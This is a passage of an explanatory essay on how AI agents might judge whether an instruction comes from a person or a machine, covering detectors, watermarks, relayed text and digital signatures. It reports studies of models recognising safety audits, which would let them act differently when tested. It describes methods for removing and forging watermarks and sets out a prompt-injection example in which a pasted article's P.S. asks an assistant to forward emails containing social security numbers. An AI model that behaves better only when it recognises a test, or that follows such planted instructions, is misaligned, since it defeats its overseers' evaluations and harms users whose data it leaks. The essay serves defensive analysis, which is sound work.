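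Those detectors are now old, but arguments about universities' use of detection, such as Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (2026), still cite the result. Later tests have been more favourable. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues reported that detectors trained on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, showed no bias against non-native speakers. Pudasaini and colleagues note that Turnitin, whose detector is common in universities, reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences. The higher figure is for single sentences, which are more like instructions than whole documents are.

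As in Garland's example, the average error rate could be low even if the rate for a minority is high. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 50 of 10,000 human messages, or 0.5%, and non-native speakers wrote 500 of the 10,000. If all 50 false flags fell on their messages, their error rate would be 10% and everyone else's would be zero. An operator would have to measure the rate separately for such groups to see the difference.

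The accuracy of AI detectors is still disputed. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports that a research review published in October 2026 found serious accuracy problems in these tools, and that researchers are urging universities to examine other evidence before accusing a student. A student can at least contest an accusation, but a colleague whose requests an agent keeps questioning may never learn that her writing style is the reason.

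### Do models recognise automated tests?

In many safety tests, a second model writes the user's messages and invents the tool results. If the tested model recognises that it is dealing with a machine, it might behave better than it would in real use, so researchers have measured how often models can tell.

Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best model reached an AUROC of 83% overall, and 95% on transcripts of agents using tools. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with newer tests and 12 models, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

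These scores show that models rank tests above real conversations fairly well, but their yes-or-no answers can still be unreliable. When Li and colleagues asked six models about real coding sessions, the models called them tests 41% of the time for sessions with Claude Opus, 53% with GPT models and 60% with Gemini. The rates differed mainly because of the style of the assistant's replies, which is not evidence about the sender.

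Recognising a test is also different from recognising a machine, because people wrote many benchmark questions and real traffic can come from a program, such as one that sorts email. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham's questions because it assumed that a real conversation always has a human user.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied a closer match to the problem of a machine sender in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which a model plays the user and simulates the surroundings for up to 30 turns. They then showed a copy of the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the copy would pick the audit half the time.

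| Tested model | Audits ranked as more realistic | After making the audits more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

For the figures in the last column, the researchers had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's actions and choose the most lifelike version to add to the conversation. The models still picked out most audits, but they had the advantage of comparing conversations in pairs. They may also have recognised audits by their scenarios, since audits create opportunities for misconduct that ordinary chats seldom contain.

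Models can also recognise an audit by its technical setting. In tests of coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside real coding software, with that software's own system prompt and tools. This change alone raised the audits' success rate with Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. Part of models' apparent ability to recognise machine writing is therefore an ability to recognise an artificial environment.

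An agent deciding whom to trust would also have to make the judgment without being asked. Some models do comment on tests unprompted. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." But GPT-5.5, which ranked 99% of audits as less realistic than a real conversation, very rarely mentioned during an audit that it might be a test.

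A model may register a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic has looked for signs in its models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises the company's finding that Claude Mythos Preview's activations indicated a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. A Substack post by jeibros about related Anthropic work gives figures of 16% to 26% for safety tests and under 1% for real conversations. If those figures are right, the signal rarely appears by mistake but is absent from most tests.

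## Can machine text be marked when it is generated?

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software puts into a text while a model generates it, so that anyone with the right key can test for it later. Detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram instead look for traces that models leave unintentionally. Because the watermark test doesn't depend on whether the text sounds like a machine, giving the model a persona would not defeat it, and a person who writes in a plain, predictable style would be no more likely than anyone else to be mistaken for a machine.

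### How a green list works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes this process at each token:

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding text to set a random number generator.
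2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token using the adjusted scores, and the software draws up new lists for the next one.

A tester needs the key and the text, but not the model. She uses the key to rebuild the lists at each position and counts the green tokens. As *BiMark* (2025) explains, whether a token is on the green list is random, so the green share of an unmarked text should be close to γ. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

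z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In unmarked text, G is γT on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of G. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a text counts as marked if z is above 4, which happens to unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 70% of a marked model's tokens are green. A 20-token instruction has 14 green tokens, against an expected 10 in unmarked text. The standard deviation is 2.24, so z is 1.8. A 200-token text has 140 green tokens, against an expected 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 5.7. The table also shows how often marked text would pass the threshold if each token had an independent 70% chance of being green.

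| Length in tokens | z when 70% are green | Marked texts with z above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 200 | 5.7 | 96% |

A 10-token text can't pass, since z would be 3.2 even if every token were green. "Delete the old backups" has about four tokens, and all four would be green in one of every 16 unmarked texts of that length.

If the operator accepted more false alarms by lowering the threshold to 14 green tokens out of 20, the test would catch 61% of marked text and wrongly flag 6% of unmarked text. That is far better than the 13% Binoculars caught at this length, but still too unreliable for deciding whether to obey a single command. Pooling ten such messages from one account would give 200 tokens, but if a model wrote only half of them, the green share would fall to 60% and z to 2.8.

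### Why predictable text carries less of the mark

These figures apply only if the model often has more than one likely word to choose from. Suppose a green word and a red word are equally likely, and δ is 2. Adding δ multiplies the odds of the green word by e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the red word starts with a probability of 99.9%, the green word's probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The model will almost always write the red word, and that token will provide no evidence of the mark.

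A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens altogether. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could then detect any marked text of at least 16 tokens, whatever its content. But when only one word is right, the software has a 50% chance of banning it (with γ at 0.5).

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", which has to continue with "Mathematica", so there is no choice of word to carry the mark. Computer code also limits the choice, because changing a term can break the program, although comments leave more freedom. Proofread text carries little of the mark because the model chose only the corrections.

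Instructions to agents often consist largely of words that can't vary. A request to pay a named supplier a specific sum into a specific account has few tokens that could carry a pattern, so its share of green tokens would probably be well below 70%.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, describes the same limit for testers who don't have the key. They can look for a watermark by repeatedly giving the model sentences they control and asking it to choose a word from a set. If the model is nearly certain of its choice, the watermark can hardly change it, and small random fluctuations can look large. This procedure can show whether a model marks its output, but not whether a particular email came from that model.

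### SynthID-Text and its reach

The main scheme in commercial use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It changes how the software picks each token but not the model's scores. The software draws several candidates using the model's normal probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each match, the software uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate a random value, such as 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value wins, and ties are settled at random. The tester recomputes the values for a text's tokens and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

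For a tournament with a single match, the winner's expected value is

½ + ¼(1 − Σ pᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and the part in brackets is the chance that the two candidates differ. With two equally likely words, the expected value is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, it is only 0.505. SynthID-Text uses many rounds to strengthen the signal, but it still needs words that could have been different.

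According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, Google has used SynthID to mark Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of SynthID in future Claude models and add marks to older models over the following months. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the change applies "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide".

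Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in October 2026. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. But the article lists only photos, video and audio as material that users can check, so an office couldn't rely on the site to check an email for a mark.

Companies can use the same watermarking method with different keys, so a test that uses Anthropic's key can't show whether another company's model wrote a text, even if that model also has a watermark. An operator who wanted to cover 20 models with different keys would need 20 tests. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of human text and the errors were independent, 18% of human messages would be flagged by at least one. Stricter thresholds would reduce this, but the tests would then need longer messages to detect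 a watermark.

### Removing and forging marks

A mark can be removed by changing enough words to bring the green count back towards chance. If rewording lowers the green share of a 200-token text from 70% to 60%, z drops from 5.7 to 2.8. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) reports that swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, summarising, and translating into another language and back can all have this effect. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because text often passes through several programs that summarise or clean it. The review therefore recommends testing marks against a chain of changes.

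*Vaporizer* (2026) tested several automatic attacks on SynthID text. Swapping and deleting words had little success. The most effective attack, paraphrasing with a model called Pegasus, brought the score below 0.5 in 14% of samples. That figure may understate the attack's success. If the scores are the usual averages, unmarked text centres on 0.5, so even removing the watermark completely would bring only about half of the samples below it. A practical detector needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging half of all human writing, and more of the paraphrased samples would probably have fallen below that threshold.

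Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, though light editing probably won't. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that another model that doesn't watermark its output could do the rewriting. Rewriting might make the text worse, because someone without the key doesn't know which words carry the watermark and has to change many of them.

An attacker can also forge a mark, so that the detector attributes text to a model that didn't write it. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues showed that attackers could learn enough about a watermark from a model's output to imitate it. *MarkSec* (2026) describes more recent attacks, in which the attacker infers the watermark's hidden rules and then makes another model favour the tokens those rules favour. *RLSpoofer* (2026) tested a method that needs neither the details of the watermark nor access to the detector.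 It used five attacking models against six watermarking schemes and found serious weaknesses.

Some watermarks may be easier to copy than others. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simplified scheme that uses one green list for the whole text, whereas the original scheme changes the list based on the preceding tokens. An attacker could presumably learn a fixed list more easily, by noticing which words a model uses unusually often.

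### How a mark should affect trust

A mark on a long text is strong evidence that a model was involved, unless someone forged the mark. By the figures in the table above, a 200-token text is about 32,000 times as likely to have a z above 4 if the marked model wrote it as if a person did. For a Binoculars flag at that length, the ratio is about 12.

The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence than the presence of one. If half of all machine-written messages come from models whose marks the operator can test for, finding no mark on a 200-token message multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 0.52. On a 20-token message, it multiplies them by 0.996, which is almost no change.

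Even the 0.52 applies only to senders who have no reason to avoid the watermark. Software adds the watermark while the model is running, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out. A careful attacker would do this, and an agent that gave extra trust to unmarked text would then give it to the attacker.

The mark can also count against honest people. Suppose a colleague drafts a long request in Polish and asks Claude to translate it. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the request carries the mark even though the colleague decided what to ask for. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and the mark doesn't identify the user. A policy of refusing marked messages would therefore block the colleague's request but accept a thief's message written by a model that doesn't mark its text.

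Forgery could cause the same problem for someone who used no AI. An attacker who can alter her messages might reword a long set of instructions to carry a mark, and the agent would then discount them. This wouldn't work on an order such as "stop the transfer", which is too short to carry a convincing mark. An attacker with that much access could also change what the message says, so ordinary editing and translation will probably discredit far more human instructions than forgery does.

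An agent can therefore reasonably treat a mark as a reason to ask a question. For example, if an account that normally sends unmarked text suddenly sends a long marked request, the agent could check with the owner before acting.

### The duty to mark text in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

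The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out a voluntary way to meet the duty, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. Images and documents generally need both a watermark and signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The code exempts "very short text", currently anything under 200 tokens, which Uuk (2026) estimates is roughly 150 words in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Most of the human prompts in *Codified Context* were shorter than that, so machine-written instructions of similar length would mostly be exempt. The code's drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

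An operator may not be able to test longer messages either. Signatories must provide a tool to detect their marks, but the code lets them restrict it to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because watermarks in plain text are less reliable. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together.

The code also allows providers to supplement watermarks with searchable logs of the text their systems generate. Even short text can be looked up in a log, but finding "delete the old backups" there would be weak evidence that a machine wrote it, because many people type the same words.

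It is less clear whether the duty covers messages between agents. The code's rules on marking don't mention agents. Uuk reports that the Commission's answers to common questions say the transparency rules apply when an agent is meant to interact with people or generate content. An email from one agent to another is generated content, and the Article's exceptions for light editing and law enforcement don't obviously cover it. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the aim as helping "natural persons" to recognise AI-generated content, which doesn't fit well with a message that only software reads. Even if the duty covers such messages, a one-line request between agents would fall below the code's length threshold.

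## What happens when a person passes on a machine's words?

Suppose an agent could always tell which account sent a message and whether a machine wrote the text. If the company's owner pasted a chatbot's paragraph into the agent's chat window, the agent would know that she sent it and that a machine wrote it, but not whether she had read it or wanted what it asked for.

A relay is a person or program that passes on an instruction that someone or something else composed. Most relays are harmless, like an assistant who forwards a manager's decision. But relaying can also launder an instruction by giving it the trust placed in the relay. For example, if a thief knows that an agent ignores commands on web pages, he could try to get the agent's owner to copy a command from his page into the chat window. The agent would then receive it as a user message from the owner's account.

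Criminals already use people this way to attack ordinary computers. In a scam called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake CAPTCHA, with instructions to fix the error or pass the test by pasting a command into the visitor's computer. The computer then runs the command with the visitor's permissions. An AI agent with a budget might also pay a stranger to send a message from a human account, and the stranger wouldn't need to know what the message was for.

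### Four ways to pass on an instruction

The table compares four situations in which the owner and a machine both play a part in an instruction. It assumes the software identifies senders correctly and the text is long enough for a test of its wording to work.

| Situation | What the channel shows | What the wording shows | What a sensible policy would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pastes machine text without reading it | Her account | A machine wrote it | Use it as information, and ask her before any costly step |
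| She reads machine text and adopts it | Her account | A machine wrote it | Treat it as her own instruction |
| A machine polishes a request she wrote | Her account | A machine wrote at least part of it | Treat it as her own instruction, if the polishing kept her meaning |
| An agent reports that she approved something | The agent's account | A machine wrote it | Treat it as a claim, and check it with her or against a record |

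A policy that judges an instruction by its channel accepts machine text that a person passed on without reading, and rejects an approval she really gave because an agent delivered it. A policy that judges by wording stops the unread text, but also stops requests she meant and wrote with AI help. Combining the two signals doesn't help in these cases. Requiring both to look human gives the same results as using the wording alone, and accepting either gives the same results as using the channel alone.

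Suppose a person pastes two machine-written requests, one that she hasn't read and one that she has read and adopted. If they arrive through the same channel with the same wording, an agent that relies only on channel and wording must treat them the same way, even though the sensible responses differ. If she pastes 1,000 such requests in a year and has read 950 of them, an agent that obeys them all carries out 50 requests she never read, and one that refuses them all blocks 950 that she meant. A better detector of machine-written text wouldn't reduce either number, because the example already assumes one that makes no mistakes.

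A user who pastes in text could add "I've read this and I want it done", but a thief could put the same sentence in the text he wants her to paste. She may also read the text without understanding it. Someone who isn't a programmer may read a whole command that a chatbot suggests without realising that it deletes her backups.

### Text with two authors

A policy that separates human from machine text also needs a rule for text that is both. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) found no consistent definition of what detectors are supposed to detect. One definition it cites covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a request the owner wrote if a chatbot corrected the spelling. Another covers only "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent" output, which would exclude anything a model wrote that was incoherent, ungrammatical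 or off-topic.

According to Geng and Poibeau, most detectors label text as either human-written or machine-written, and few try to identify what the model contributed. Human editing makes even those labels less accurate.

A detector that measured how much of the text a machine wrote would not solve the problem either. If the owner writes "Pay Sam's invoice" and a chatbot adds three polite sentences, the machine wrote most of the words, but the owner made the decision. If she writes four sentences and the chatbot changes one digit of the account number, the payment goes to the wrong account even though she wrote nearly all the words.

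Joint authorship is already common. Geng and Poibeau cite research that found traces of model-written text in student essays, academic papers and Wikipedia, and even in people's spoken vocabulary. If people are picking up models' habits, a sentence can sound machine-written even when a person wrote it without a model's help.

Over half the requests in *RealSWE*'s coding logs were machine-worded. The share may be lower in an ordinary office, since programmers probably use AI more than most people. But as machine-worded requests become more common, a policy based on wording will cast doubt on more and more requests that people meant. Many of those would come from colleagues who have a model translate their messages.

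### A hidden request in a copied article

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked the assistant to take special care over side effects when an instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, when the user may have made a mistake, or when it is unclear where the instruction came from. OpenAI's example of an unclear source is a user who pastes in text that contains malicious instructions, without reading it carefully or putting it in quotation marks. In such cases, the assistant should lean towards asking the user before doing anything potentially damaging.

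In one worked example, a user asks for help drafting an email that summarises an article about productivity, and pastes the article below the request. The pasted text gives five ordinary tips, followed by a P.S. that asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number, and forward any matches to an outside address. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the summary, point out the P.S., and ask whether the user wants this done or copied it by accident. The assistant should send nothing unless the user asks again.

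The chain of command alone would not have settled this. Unquoted text in a user message normally has the user's authority, so the P.S. starts with the same authority as the request for a summary. Quotation marks around the article would have removed that authority, but people seldom add them. Chat software can tell pasting from typing, so it could mark pasted text automatically, but it would also mark a request that the user had drafted in another program and pasted in.

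The assistant therefore has to notice that the P.S. doesn't fit the task. That is easy when the address is "attacker@example.com", as in OpenAI's example. A line such as "copy in our accountant", followed by a plausible address, would be much harder to spot, because many users would write such a line themselves.

Asking the user helps because it separates one action from the text around it. A "yes" to "Should I forward your emails containing SSN to this address?" is far better evidence of what she wants than her pasting a page that contains those words. But she might confirm without reading the question, just as she pasted the article without reading it. Unnecessary questions make this more likely, so her answers to the important ones become less informative. OpenAI warns that asking about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

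*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, also covers relayed text. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. Claude should treat a sender as a user or an operator (the business or developer that deploys Claude) based on the sender's role in the conversation, so another AI can be either.

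Anthropic also considers user messages that include text supposedly from the operator or Anthropic. Without verification, Claude should be wary of giving this text more than a user's level of trust. It can be less wary if following the text would make it more cautious, because it would usually follow such a request from a user anyway. For example, if the operator allows swearing and the pasted text forbids it, Claude can stop swearing.

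This suggests a way to handle some relayed instructions without knowing who wrote them. If the owner pastes a notice "from IT" that tells the agent to ask before deleting files, the agent can safely follow it even if it is fake. But the source matters a great deal if the notice tells the agent to stop asking. This approach is imperfect because instructions that sound cautious can also do damage, as when a fake notice to suspend all payments leaves a supplier unpaid.

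### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its system had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would put debugging information.

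The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output to it. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

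Every part of the system identified the sender correctly. The request to open the file came from the compiler, which had permission. But the operating system had no information about whom the compiler was acting for. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep their authority separate. The user who caused the damage was presumably human, so a rule that favoured human requests would have made no difference.

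Hardy considered having the compiler check file names. But users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some users might have legitimate access to the compiler's own directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file there. Each new rule either opened a security hole or broke a program that had worked. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then let programs state which of their two authorities they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

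Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her output file instead of typing the file's name. If she had no right to change the billing records, she would have no capability for those records and so could not pass one to the compiler.

An agent with access to email is in much the same position as the compiler. In OpenAI's example, the user gives the agent the power to search and forward messages, but whoever wrote the P.S. directs how it uses that power. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in *Humans welcome to observe*, noting that agents often need broad permissions to be useful and may leak confidential documents as a result. The person who pastes the text is also a kind of confused deputy, because she lends her authority to an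 author she has never met.

If the agent's only capability while summarising the article had been to write drafts, the P.S. would have failed no matter who wrote it or how convincing it was. Capabilities help less when the task requires a dangerous power. Hardy's compiler could keep its two jobs apart because a programmer wrote separate code for each. An agent works out what to do from text, so if it has permission to forward email for a legitimate reason, hidden text can still lead it to forward the wrong message.

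### Reported approvals

A machine can also pass on a person's decision, as when Sam's assistant writes to the owner's agent, "She approved the transfer this morning." The message could be false even if Sam's assistant is honest. The owner may have approved a smaller transfer, or said "sounds good" about something else. The assistant may also have gotten the claim from hidden text on a web page.

OpenAI requires an assistant to keep to an agreed scope of work unless the "original user or developer" approves a change. By that standard, another agent's report isn't enough to widen the scope. OpenAI also wants the scope written in a structured record, with fields such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline. The record should also include a time when the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new scope.

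Such a record makes some false reports easy to catch. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London, and the assistant first proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. Suppose the user agrees, and another agent later reports that she has approved a $6,000 hotel. The assistant can see that this exceeds the budget and ask her, without judging how trustworthy the other agent sounds. The record is less useful if the report concerns a $600 restaurant bill that fits the budget but has nothing to do with the trip's purpose. It is also only as reliable as the process that writes it, which is one reason to want signed delegation.

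Under Anthropic's rules for agents that manage other agents, the weight given to a report depends on whether it comes from the managing agent or a subagent. When one copy of Claude directs others as subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions. It should treat what they send back only as information. If a subagent says that the owner approved a payment, the managing agent should treat this as a claim. But if the managing agent tells a subagent the same thing, the claim is part of an instruction that the subagent should normally follow.

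The arrangement is sensible for dividing up work, since subagents could do very little if they questioned every order. But if the agent directing them wrongly believes that something was approved, that mistake can spread to every subagent. Claude's general caution about harmful instructions still applies, though a payment that looks routine would give a subagent no reason for concern. Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance on these settings.

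### People behind the agents on Moltbook

People can also make their own words look like a machine's. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents where humans were only supposed to watch, launched on January 27, 2026. Jiang and colleagues collected 44,411 posts from its first five days and treated the accounts behind them as agents. A single account could heavily distort the data. One made 4,535 nearly identical posts, less than ten seconds apart.

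The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. People could post as an "agent" by sending the site a simple web request, and the site didn't check whether an AI was involved. The database also exposed the keys that controlled every agent's account, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. Wiz also edited an existing post without logging in.

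Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The ratio of accounts to owners does not prove this by itself, because one person could set up 88 agents and leave them to decide what to post.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to answer the second question from the timing of posts. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

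CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 55,932 accounts in the data, 9,838 (fewer than a fifth) had at least five posts. Among these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

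The wording of the posts did not help identify which group an account belonged to. Li searched for simple features, such as promotional phrases and reports of completed tasks, and found no significant association between them and the rhythm of posting. A more sophisticated analysis of the text might have found one.

The percentages are rough because an agent might post irregularly when its server fails or it finds little to reply to, and a person could schedule their own posts every four hours. Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown to validate the method, but says in one place that human-operated accounts returned first because everyone had to reconnect their agents by hand, and in another that scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no manual work.

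Even a perfect measure of timing would not show whose purposes an account served. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and calls the result "delegated agency". An agent that posts every four hours without further help may still be advertising what its owner told it to. But its replies also depend on what other agents say, so the owner doesn't control every word.

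Moltbook required accounts to pass a test before posting, but 10a Labs found that people could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post by script. 10a Labs also identified two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which used data up to March 29, still could not determine whether any given account was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

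An agent that trusted other agents more than people would therefore have been easy to fool on Moltbook, because anyone could post as an agent. 10a Labs classed 3,378 of 228,684 posts as explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers. They did not measure how many agents obeyed. They argue that such posts are dangerous whether a person or an autonomous agent is behind them. An agent told to send away its owner's passwords has the same reason to refuse in either case.

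## What can a digital signature prove about an instruction?

When Sam's assistant reports that the owner approved a transfer, her agent has only the assistant's word for it. The owner could avoid this by adding a digital signature to her approval, using a secret key that only she holds. Anyone can then check that the message was signed with that key and hasn't been altered since. Unlike a detector or a watermark, a signature works equally well on short and long messages.

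### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose the owner wants her agent to pay an invoice. Her phone holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the software around her agent stores the matching public key.

1. She types "Pay Sam's invoice of $600". Her phone adds the time, an expiry time ten minutes later, the name of the agent that should receive the message, and a serial number that it will never use again.
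2. The phone puts all of this through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different number.
3. The phone combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, and sends the message and signature together.
4. The software hashes the message it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.
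5. The software checks the recipient, the expiry time and whether it has seen the serial number before. If everything is in order, it records the serial number and passes the text to the model.

In a toy example of RSA, a widely used scheme from the 1970s, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the phone calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The software then calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If a thief had changed $600 to $6,000, the hash would almost certainly no longer match. Anyone can work out the private key from a number as small as 33, but real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and no published method can recover the private key from a number that large on today's computers.

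The table shows what these checks would do in six situations.

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief changes the amount | Rejected | The hash no longer matches the signature |
| A thief sends the message to a colleague's agent | Rejected | It names a different recipient |
| A thief sends a second copy to the same agent | Rejected | The serial number is already on record |
| The owner signs a chatbot's text without reading it | Accepted | Her key signed it |
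| The owner signs a command she misunderstands | Accepted | Her key signed it |
| A malicious program on her phone uses the key | Accepted | Her key signed it |

The signature alone doesn't stop a replay, because a copy of the message has the same valid signature. The software stops replays by checking each message's serial number against a record of those already used, but this check can fail. If two servers receive copies at the same moment, both may look up the number, find no record of it and pay. To prevent this, the software has to look up and record the number in one indivisible step that covers every server.

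A signature is evidence about the owner only if she alone controls the key. Even then, it doesn't show that she wrote the text, read it or meant it. If she signed everything she pasted, the 50 unread requests a year in the earlier example would all have valid signatures.

A signature doesn't show who chose the words, but this can be an advantage when judging authority. If a colleague has a model translate her request from Polish and signs the translation, an agent that relies on signatures won't mistrust it for sounding like a machine.

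### Signatures that identify agents

Websites also need to know which program is contacting them. Programs often identify themselves by a line of text called the User-Agent, which anyone can copy, or by a network address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents out its servers. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) describe how programs can use signatures instead. They wrote it for the Web Bot Auth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. HTTP is the system of requests and replies that browsers and other programs use to communicate with websites.

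Under this protocol, an agent signs part of each request and includes the web address where it publishes its public keys. The website receiving the request fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. The address identifies the agent, so the website will still recognise the agent after its keys change.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major caution that it doesn't identify the agent's operator, and isn't evidence that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. They define the agent's user as either a human or another system, and the protocol doesn't distinguish between the two. They also warn against inferring anything from a missing signature, including whether the sender is human. Honest programs can therefore use Web Bot Auth to identify themselves, but people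 can't use it to prove that they are human.

The signature may also cover as little as the site's domain name and the address of the agent's keys. Such a signature is valid for any page or action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Someone who copied such a signature from a request to read a supplier's price list could attach it to an order on the same site.

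The signature doesn't protect the body of a request, where an instruction would usually be, unless the agent adds a hash of the body and signs that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

Two programs can sign the same request, for example when Alice's agent works through a browser that another company runs. If the browser's signature covers the agent's, it shows that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed. It doesn't show that the agent authorised the browser to act on the agent's behalf, so a series of valid signatures doesn't prove that each program had permission to act for the one before it.

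The protocol's latest version, from September 1, 2026, was still an active IETF working-group draft, but companies already use it. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the address of that agent's public keys and notes that end users can control the agent. Akamai, which delivers web traffic for other companies, checks signatures on its own servers and lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the request. A blog post, *web-bot-auth*, reports that Vercel and Amazon's cloud service also support the protocol. It adds that Cloudflare recommends an expiry time of about a minute but doesn't check one-time numbers, which would give an attacker about a minute to replay a signed request.

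### Delegation to an agent

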